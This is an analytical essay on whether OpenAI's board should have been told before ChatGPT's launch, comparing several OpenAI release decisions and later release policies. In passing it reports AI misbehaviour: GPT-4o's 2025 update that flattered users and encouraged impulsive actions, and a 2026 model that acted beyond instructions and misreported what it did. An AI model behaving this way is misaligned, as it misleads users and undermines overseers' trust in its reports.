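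## Whether the launch was a decision for the board

OpenAI's outside directors had no formal notice of ChatGPT, and Altman does not claim otherwise. Whether he should have notified them depends partly on what "involving the board" means, since emailing the directors is a much smaller step than asking them to vote.

### The case for leaving it to management

Altman's court filing and the reply that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote in The Economist supply most of the argument that management could launch ChatGPT by itself:

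1. A very similar model was already on sale through the API.
2. The directors knew that OpenAI was planning a chat product.
3. Nobody expected the release to have a large effect.
4. A chief executive need not tell the board about a small release of existing technology that fits a plan it already knows.

The first premise is broadly true. Dialogue training made the model easier to use, but nobody has argued that it gave ChatGPT dangerous new abilities.

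The second premise is probably also true, but it helps Altman less than it seems to, because the chat product the directors knew about was supposed to use GPT-4 and come out in 2023.

The staff's low forecasts support the third premise. But if Lightcap remembers correctly, the executives spent a whole meeting on the release, which is a lot of attention for something too minor to mention to the directors. Their doubts seem to have been mostly commercial, though, and commercial decisions are management's responsibility.

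The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is a claim about boards in general rather than about ChatGPT. The premise has some merit. OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a new model for developers, in the same week, and no director is known to have complained about not being told. Directors who give a company three hours a week can't follow every model update, so someone has to choose what they hear about. At most companies, the chief executive does this.

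### The case for notice

Free public access opened the model to anyone, not just paying developers, though its capabilities had hardly changed. Some ordinary people had already used OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, but those companies had chosen a purpose for the model and could add their own checks, while ChatGPT's users decided for themselves what to ask it. The builders seem to have compared the models but not their audiences, so a director who asked who would use ChatGPT might have been the first to raise the question.

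The other argument is that a board cannot oversee what it does not hear about. *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (Channel Futures, 2024) reports that Toner, in her 2024 podcast interview, described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit to the company". She said the board was supposed to provide independent oversight, "not just helping a CEO to raise more money". This argument applies even if ChatGPT was not dangerous, because if the chief executive passes on only what he considers important, the directors have to assess his judgement using information he selected.

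Taken literally, though, it would require management to report everything, and directors who receive everything soon stop reading, so the board needs some test of importance. ChatGPT would have met most sensible tests because it opened OpenAI's language models to a new audience and, after disagreement among the executives, reversed a plan that the directors probably knew about.

### Telling, consulting and asking for approval

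People who argue about the launch often run together three different demands.

| Demand | What Altman would have had to do | Who makes the go/no-go decision |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Send the directors a message before 30 November | Management |
| Consulting | Ask for their views early enough to change the plan | Management, after listening |
| Asking for approval | Put the release to a vote and wait for the result | The board |

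The complaints that Toner, McCauley and Zilis made are all about the board not being informed of the launch. None of them is reported to have said that the launch needed a vote.

Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project using an existing model. That is a good reason for not asking the board to approve the launch, but a much weaker reason for not emailing the board about it, because an email takes little effort even when the news is minor.

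Whether Altman should have consulted the board is harder to judge. OpenAI had only two weeks, with Thanksgiving in the middle, but the directors could have held a conference call. Nobody has reported whether Altman consulted them about earlier releases such as DALL·E 2. If he hadn't, it would have been strange to make an exception for a chatbot that his staff expected to flop.

### An illustrative calculation

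A small calculation shows why the three demands can have different answers. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose OpenAI's executives gave ChatGPT a 2% chance of attracting a very large audience. An email to the six outside directors would take an hour to write, an hour in total to read, and four hours of executives' time to answer questions, or six hours in all. If the large audience came and OpenAI was unprepared, its staff would spend an extra 10,000 hours on emergencies, about five people's work for a year. A good question from a director might prompt preparations that avoid this.

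Let *q* be the chance that the email leads to such a question and that OpenAI acts on it. The expected saving in hours is:

0.02 × *q* × 10,000 = 200*q*

The email is worth sending if 200*q* is more than 6, so *q* has to be more than 3%. If there is also a 1% chance that news of the launch leaks to a competitor, and this would do damage worth 1,000 hours, the expected loss rises from six hours to sixteen, and *q* has to be more than 8%.

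Now suppose OpenAI has to delay the launch by a week while the directors meet and vote, and loses 1,000 hours as a result. The saving of 200*q* hours is always less than 1,000, because *q* cannot be more than 1. On these numbers, Altman should have told the directors but not waited for their approval.

The calculation counts only the time of OpenAI's staff, and including harm to users or society could greatly change the result for approval. If an unprepared launch to a very large audience did damage worth a million hours, a vote would be worthwhile whenever *q* was more than 5%. So two people who agreed about ChatGPT's chances of success could still disagree about whether the board should have voted, because they disagreed about how much harm a success could do.

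### The duty of oversight

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law puts a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board, but the board can leave daily management to officers such as the chief executive. The directors then have a duty of oversight, which the Delaware courts set out in *Caremark* (1996) and later decisions. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for bringing important risks to their attention, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

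Directors can meet this standard very easily, and plaintiffs seldom win such cases. Courts expect more where a risk is central to what the company does. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no regular procedure for hearing about food safety. These cases concerned businesses with shareholders. Similar principles apply to charities, but the state attorney general usually enforces them.

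None of this obliges a board to approve products or to hear about each one before it goes on sale, but it does make the directors responsible for getting the information they need. Toner's remark that she was "used to" a poorly informed board is a complaint about Altman, but it also suggests that the directors had tolerated the problem for some time. They could have passed a resolution requiring notice of any public release. No published account mentions one, and if there was none, Altman broke no explicit instruction.

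That doesn't fully excuse him. Officers have their own duty to pass on information they know, or should know, the board would want. The directors are also at a disadvantage in writing reporting rules, because they may not know what information they are missing.

A charity's mission determines which decisions are important, and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about what theirs required. Hours after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors on a video call that they were endangering the company and violating their responsibilities. Toner answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, as Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times that month. If Toner was right about the directors' duty, they might need to examine a launch even if it was excellent for the company.

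### David Schizer's testimony

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness on these duties in *Musk v. Altman* on 7 May 2026. Schizer, who had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, told the jury mainly about the customary practices of nonprofits.

Schizer said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. The board oversees the officers and employees who manage the organisation. One of its most important jobs is to choose the chief executive, evaluate their work and dismiss them if they are not advancing the mission.

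Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then described things that Altman had allegedly done and asked whether they fitted normal nonprofit practice. Schizer had to assume that Molo's facts were true. He said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article, reported that some of the questions were about products that OpenAI had launched without the board's knowledge. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer answered.

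The example in that article is Microsoft's test of GPT-4, and no published report gives Schizer's opinion of the ChatGPT launch. His principle would cover the launch only if it was important enough to report to the board, which is disputed. "Withholding" also suggests that Altman knew the directors would want to hear about it, but he might not have thought to tell them.

OpenAI and Microsoft challenged Schizer over his pay, experience and qualifications. He charged $1,500 an hour, estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000, and had never been an expert witness before. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, suggested that he was unqualified because he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to evaluate what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. His reply is convincing in general,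 but applying it to ChatGPT requires knowing how much the program differed from what OpenAI was already selling.

OpenAI then called its own experts. Musk had tried to exclude two of them as repetitive, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had refused because each side could spend its limited trial time as it liked. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified that Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. The examples in Local News Matters concern the nonprofit's deals with Microsoft and with its own for-profit arm, not what a chief executive should tell the board. Coates said that some of Schizer's opinions on those deals had no quantitative analysis behind them.

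Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, looked at the 100 largest US charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. He also mentioned the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey candy company.

The Hershey comparison partly helps management's case. Nobody would expect Hershey to tell the school's trustees about every new chocolate bar. But the trust's purpose is to educate children, and chocolate sales only fund that work. OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AI benefits people, so its products are much closer to the work the directors are there to supervise. The jurors decided the case on the basis of the filing deadline, so they never had to choose between the experts.

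### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The argument for notifying the board beforehand holds if there was a real possibility that ChatGPT would attract a large audience, even though hardly anyone could have predicted the size of its success. There were some signs that it might attract one.

OpenAI had seen a similar reaction to DALL·E 2 earlier that year. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Toner works, noted in a December 2022 newsletter that the internet was soon full of screenshots of ChatGPT conversations, as it had been after DALL·E 2. The newsletter came out after the launch, so it does not show that anyone predicted the reaction, but OpenAI could have drawn on the same precedent in November. ChatGPT also lacked DALL·E 2's early limits on access, and at least one employee had suggested in the Slack poll that a million people might use it.

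There was also good evidence that the launch would not cause a sensation. Other recent chatbots had flopped, and developers had been using GPT-3.5 models for months without much public excitement.

*ChatGPT Dominance*, an essay by an AI researcher, helps to explain why people in the field misjudged the public. It says researchers had already experienced most of the public's shock at ChatGPT with GPT-3, or perhaps earlier. OpenAI's staff had got over their own surprise two years before and seem not to have considered that it would be new to most people.

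For this reason, a second look might have been useful. Two of the outside directors, Adam D'Angelo of Quora and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, had built websites for very large audiences. They might have asked what would happen if the program caught on, but they might equally have shared the staff's low expectations, especially if they had seen GPT-4 and found the older model dull by comparison.

Better testing would not have settled the matter. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. People also cannot tell from testing a model how many users it will attract.

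### How rivals reacted

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT because people might ask a chatbot questions instead of searching Google. The company moved teams onto AI products and created a "green lane" to speed those products through its internal reviews. It announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023.

Companies in China reacted too. By early March 2023, virtually every major technology company there was keen to develop a chatbot, and Baidu had announced plans to release one, according to *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

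It is less clear how much difference the November launch made. The stronger GPT-4 chatbot that OpenAI had planned for early 2023 would probably have alarmed Google at least as much, and fear of competitors already seems to have affected OpenAI's timing. The launch probably brought the rush forward by a few months. A board with a duty to humanity would still have reason to consider that effect, which the builders could not have found by comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT.

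### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner made this criticism in print in October 2023, when she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET. The paper examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they fail to follow through.

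The paper describes four ways of doing this. A sender can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, accept a cost at the start, take on a continuing cost, or pay up front for something that may earn the money back. The three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of democratic values, and companies that release large language models.

In that case study, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is an example of a deliberate signal. It was a detailed public account of the model's risks, and researchers received it well. But the three argued that it did little to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They wrote that the launch created a sense of urgency at large technology companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. This looked to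 them like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They contrasted the launch with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, which they saw as a way of avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

The paper treats the launch as an action that sent a message OpenAI had not intended, and does not accuse the company of trying to start a race. It also supposes that OpenAI published no detailed safety testing for ChatGPT because GPT-3.5 was already in widespread use. Toner had therefore acknowledged Altman's main defence, that the model was not new, seven months before she complained in public that the board had not been told. Her two positions are consistent, because releasing a familiar model can still have large effects.

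### Altman's objection and Toner's stake

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him. In an email to colleagues that Metz and colleagues saw, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic one about how hard it is to understand what AI developers intend.

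Altman's concern was reasonable. A regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company, and many chief executives would expect a director to raise it privately first. But he was reprimanding a director whose job was to supervise him. Senior leaders at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* says Altman also set directors against one another to force her out. The article summarises a New Yorker report based on one unnamed source.

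According to Fortune, Toner has said that the conflict reached a crisis after the paper appeared. Axios (2023) called the dispute over the paper "one source of tension", and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes it as one of several conflicts that autumn, including Sutskever's anger when Altman promoted another researcher to the same level.

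Toner has a personal stake in how people judge the launch, because she criticised its effects in print, clashed with Altman over what she had written, and lost her board seat soon afterwards. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports that she spends most of her time at CSET on "catastrophic risks". That work may also lead her to set a low bar for what a board should hear about.

Her stake is mostly a reason for caution about her view that the launch was important, since Altman does not dispute that she had no notice. The paper shows that she already held this view before anyone tried to remove her, so she did not invent it to get back at Altman. But she published it almost eleven months after the launch, when ChatGPT's popularity was already clear, so it can't show what she would have thought of an email about a "research preview" in November 2022.

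### Why the outcome does not settle it

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending he had told them was real.

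Anyone who judges the ChatGPT launch now has the same problem. The complaint that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT sounds outrageous because ChatGPT is famous. It sounds much more ordinary when the product is described as a demo called "Chat with GPT-3.5" that staff expected to attract a few tens of thousands of users.

One way to correct for this is to imagine that ChatGPT had flopped and OpenAI had quietly closed it in January 2023. McCauley's objection to an unannounced "major release" would lose most of its force, because it depends on the release being major. Toner's objection, that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions affecting its mission, would still hold, because a company that can open a new kind of service to the public without any director outside management hearing of it has the same gap in its procedures however many people use the service.

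ChatGPT made OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world, but neither that success nor Google's code red is evidence of whether Altman was right to leave the directors out.

Evidence from before 30 November could show that Altman was wrong not to tell the board about the launch in advance. Board minutes from 2022 might show that the directors had asked to hear about public releases. Notes from the executives' meeting might show that someone thought a very large audience was a serious possibility, or suggested telling the directors, and that Altman decided against it. Staff who dealt with abuse might have warned that they could not cope with a consumer service. Other documents could show that his decision was reasonable, for example if the board had left research previews to management, or had been content to learn about small releases afterwards. No such records have been published.

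## Other OpenAI releases: a single lapse or a pattern

Without internal records from November 2022, the next best way to judge the ChatGPT launch is to compare it with OpenAI's other releases. Four are documented well enough to compare: GPT-4 in March 2023, a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India, GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The questions for each are who decided, what review took place, whether the board knew, and what happened to objections.

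### GPT-4: months of testing

OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. Altman told the senators that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

Much of this work involved outsiders. Experts in AI safety looked for false answers, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help spread weapons, and security researchers also had early access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks tried early versions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Most of the researchers who posted about such experiments with ChatGPT ran them informally, on the public version, after the launch.

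OpenAI also gave safety figures for GPT-4, which it had not done for ChatGPT. Altman told the senators that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, which implies that GPT-3.5 responded to such requests more than five times as often. Although some of the improvement may have come from what OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's users, as its policy of iterative deployment would predict, the public still got the model with weaker safeguards first.

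In November 2022, OpenAI was already running a long review of GPT-4 with outside experts, so it knew how to do one. ChatGPT's builders explained its lighter review by saying they had not thought of it as a completely new risk. That explanation is more believable because OpenAI was giving much more attention to GPT-4, which it did consider new. Altman presented GPT-4's testing as an example of what OpenAI does before releasing "each new version of our models", but nothing public shows that ChatGPT was tested on that scale.

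The outside directors' involvement with GPT-4 looks much less thorough. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay by a GPT-4 red-teamer named Nathan, says the board did not know about the model's jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and had not tried the model before its early release. This can only apply to the outside directors, who had been shown a demonstration of GPT-4 by OpenAI in summer 2022. But watching a demonstration is very different from using a model, and a company is unlikely to demonstrate its model's worst failures.

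The directors also seem to have received wrong information about the review. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint review body with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The story comes from Hagey's insiders, and Altman may have made an honest mistake. "Winter 2022" probably means around December, since GPT-4 did not exist the previous winter. If so, Altman was briefing the directors on GPT-4 within weeks of launching ChatGPT without telling them. That supports his claim that he thought ChatGPT was minor more than it supports the idea that he told the board nothing.

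It is unclear who made the final decision to release GPT-4. One known objection came from OpenAI, which warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Some of the public could therefore use a version of GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before OpenAI officially released it. Microsoft told the UK government that this limited preview followed several rounds of red-teaming.

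### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft had already given some users in India access to GPT-4 without the DSB's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Microsoft did this through Bing before the DSB had evaluated the model. Windows Central described the test as a major breach of confidence.

It is uncertain when Microsoft began using GPT-4 in its India tests. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, based on "earlier models". That describes how the tests began, so Microsoft could have switched to GPT-4 later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the switch cannot have happened earlier than that and probably came within a few months of the ChatGPT launch, before or after.

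In Hagey's account, the outside directors learned of the test from an employee's question, not from Altman. *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on that account by the blogger thezvi, says Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test and did not tell the directors about the breach. But Microsoft ran the test, and it is unclear when Altman learned of it. If he found out late, he is responsible only for not telling the directors.

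Some users in India did complain. Semafor found 2022 posts on a Microsoft forum, including one from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which bot the users meant. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, first said there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The posts show that Microsoft had no reliable way of getting complaints from the test to the people who could act on them. They are not evidence that GPT-4 was dangerous, because they may concern an older model.

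Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her argument about precedent is better than one based on harm, because nobody has shown that the test hurt anyone. Although she was appearing in a case against OpenAI, she does not seem to have been trying to make it look as bad as possible, since she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

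The outside directors learned of the India test in much the same way as they learned of the ChatGPT launch. The test was a clearer breach, though, because the companies had a rule for reviewing new models and GPT-4 was plainly one. Nobody has shown that the rule covered ChatGPT.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing clearance

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Piedmont Exedra reported that Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a DSB review and that Altman told the directors it did not need one.

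Murati described a similar dispute in her video deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She testified that she then sent the model to the DSB as a precaution.

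Peters did not name the model, but it was very probably GPT-4 Turbo. In summarizing Hagey's account, thezvi tells the same story about that model and adds that the head lawyer denied giving the clearance.

Toner said GPT-4 Turbo had no DSB review, but Murati said she sent the model for one. They may have been talking about different models. The DSB may have looked at GPT-4 Turbo only after its release, or Toner may not have known what Murati had done. As chief technology officer, Murati would normally know more about a review than an outside director, but in Hagey's account the model also skipped the DSB. Toner and Murati agree that Altman thought a review was unnecessary and said so to Murati and the directors.

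Murati's testimony does not by itself show that Altman lied. Peters wrote that she testified to a lie, while Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, was at first more cautious, writing that Altman had "incorrectly" told her about the clearance. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she may not have been present when they spoke to each other. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or taken a vague answer as a yes. Murati called the difference between their accounts "misalignment".

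Murati's record as a witness is mixed. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, wrote that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". She supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo against Altman, then was the first to sign the employees' letter that threatened a walkout over his dismissal. She has since founded a competitor to OpenAI. However, her account of the legal clearance has been consistent. Thezvi lists the episode among the examples Sutskever had collected by autumn 2023, before she founded her company or anyone had sued. Most of this evidence still seems to come from Murati, so the memo does not independently confirm her account.

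Altman's known position, as Toner reported it, is that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. That is reasonable, since a cheaper version of a model that the DSB had already reviewed might not cross a new capability threshold. Even thezvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, wrote that skipping the review "was not crazy". But if Altman was confident that the model did not need a review, he did not have to attribute the decision to the lawyers.

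Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In his reported replies, Altman defended his honesty in general. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is a good reason to be wary of how Musk's side selected its evidence, but it does not rebut what Murati said about Kwon.

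### The update that flattered users

OpenAI gave a detailed account of the April 2025 case. It began sending users an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

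The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's first version had a milder fault of the same kind. It was wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers.

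In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the checks that a new version had to go through:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch and mostly covered harm by malicious users
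- a trial with a small number of real users, whose ratings and habits OpenAI compared with those of other users

For frontier models, OpenAI added red-teaming by staff and outsiders, as well as tests for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Faced with a choice between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

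By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

This process was far more developed than anything ChatGPT's builders have described, but it had a similar weakness. The builders launched ChatGPT knowing that it made things up, and in 2025 OpenAI still used its evaluations of false answers and deception mostly to track progress and rarely to stop a release. The tests that could block a release were also mainly about malicious users, although the flattery affected ordinary people asking for advice.

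OpenAI was unusually candid about the testers, which makes that part of its account easy to believe. It was less informative about who was responsible, writing that "we" decided to launch without naming anyone or mentioning the board. There would be little reason to expect directors to hear about every such update in advance, since OpenAI had released five major ones in about a year.

### The decisions side by side

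| Release | Who decided | Review beforehand | What the board knew | What happened to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Altman, probably with Schulman settling the builders' argument | Comparison with older models, brief red-teaming; DSB role unknown | No formal notice to outside directors | Executives debated their doubts, then launched |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Unclear | More than six months of testing, outside experts, DSB | Saw a demonstration; reportedly got wrong information about approvals | Microsoft put the model into Bing despite OpenAI's warning |
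| GPT-4 test in India, probably late 2022 | Microsoft | No DSB approval | One director heard from an employee | Microsoft missed users' complaints |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unclear | Witnesses disagree about the DSB | Altman said no review was needed | Murati checked with Kwon and says she sent the model to the DSB |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI named nobody | Automated tests, staff checks, trial with users | Unknown | OpenAI overruled testers, then withdrew the update within days |

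The table is more consistent with OpenAI's release process becoming more formal, with exceptions, than with it staying informal throughout. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a long, well-documented review while ChatGPT was getting a short one. By 2025 it had regular stages of testing even for a change of personality, and it noticed its mistake within three days, whereas in late 2022 its tool for monitoring misuse had kept failing as ChatGPT grew.

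OpenAI's launch of the original GPT-4o in May 2024 falls between the two. A representative of its preparedness team told reporters that the testing timetable was tight, so he agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. The team practised the tests beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, the Sun Journal reported. Although OpenAI was still in a hurry, this team, unlike ChatGPT's builders, had described in advance what it would do if the results were bad.

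In most of the exceptions, someone at OpenAI considered the release small. ChatGPT used a model that developers already had, GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of GPT-4, and OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle". The India test may also fit, since it was a trial in one country, but Microsoft's reasons for not waiting are unknown. The recurring weakness therefore seems to be in how the company sorted releases into large and small, because a careful review does little good if an executive can decide informally that a model does not need it.

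OpenAI came close to this conclusion itself when it wrote, as one of its lessons from the flattery episode, that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The lesson was about telling users what had changed, not about telling directors. It was also much easier to see in 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, than on the day it launched, when it had none. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that ChatGPT was too minor to mention to the board.

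Murati had complained about hurry and informality before any of these releases. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was creating chaos, and that in practice OpenAI's approach was to do everything and "do it fast". She asked him to come to her directly and to set up proper reviews when he was unsure how something was going. Her complaint was about management in general, but it is some evidence that the two-week rush to launch ChatGPT was not unusual for OpenAI.

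The evidence about the board shows a clearer pattern. Between late 2022 and November 2023, the outside directors reportedly got no advance notice of ChatGPT, learned of the India test from an employee, and received a false account of the GPT-4 approvals. Altman did tell them his view of GPT-4 Turbo, but the other incidents support their complaint that they could not rely on him for information. This evidence relies heavily on Toner, McCauley and the people who spoke to Hagey, and it covers only about a year.

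### How far four cases can go

All four cases are public because something went wrong or because someone wanted to make a point. Altman described the testing of GPT-4 to reassure senators. Musk's lawyers had a clear motive to bring up the India test and GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI explained the flattery episode because its users had already noticed it. A release that went through a proper review and caused no trouble would not lead to testimony or a post-mortem.

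This matters for any claim about how often OpenAI cut corners. Suppose, hypothetically, that it made 40 release decisions in these years and handled 36 properly. The other four would still be enough to fill a table like the one above. The closest we have to a real count is OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o. If those include the April update, OpenAI withdrew one of the five, but the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed.

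The cases are not fully independent either. The India test and the disputed approvals both concern GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo was a version of the same model. The cases also share a chief executive, a review body and several witnesses. Four separate lapses by different people would be much stronger evidence about the company as a whole.

Looking only at publicly known cases can hide lapses as well as exaggerate them. The India test might never have become public if an employee had not mentioned it to a director, and people outside the company would usually not learn of a skipped review that harmed nobody. The cases show that OpenAI's release process failed more than once, but they don't establish how often it failed.

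Two reports from the same week in September 2026 show how much conclusions about OpenAI's releases depend on the cases chosen. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a new model after tests found that it could act beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done. Someone who began with that case would conclude that OpenAI's reviews can stop a launch. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that staff had written emails worrying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Both reports may well be right, since a company can act on its test results and still ignore employees who say the tests themselves are unsafe.

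## Later release rules, and whether they would have covered ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI had no published policy on which releases needed a safety review, and nobody has shown that the Deployment Safety Board looked at ChatGPT. Since then OpenAI has written several such policies, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about the most capable AI models. None of them applies to a launch in 2022, but checking the launch against them can help show whether the gap that the outside directors complained about still exists.

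It helps to know what triggers a review under each rule, who must hear about a release in advance, and who can stop the release. Most triggers depend on what a model can do or how much computing went into it, and ChatGPT was unremarkable in both respects.

### Reviews based on dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's main written policy on releases is its *Preparedness Framework*, first issued in December 2023. The April 2025 version seems to be the latest, since OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of that version. It may not last much longer, because in August 2026 OpenAI described the original framework as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

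The framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if no release is planned. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity.

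Before a release, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports and recommends whether to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leadership therefore still decides whether to release a model, as it did in 2022, but an executive who wants to hurry a release now has to overrule written advice.

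GPT-3.5 would almost certainly have fallen short of High. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which was based on far more capable models.

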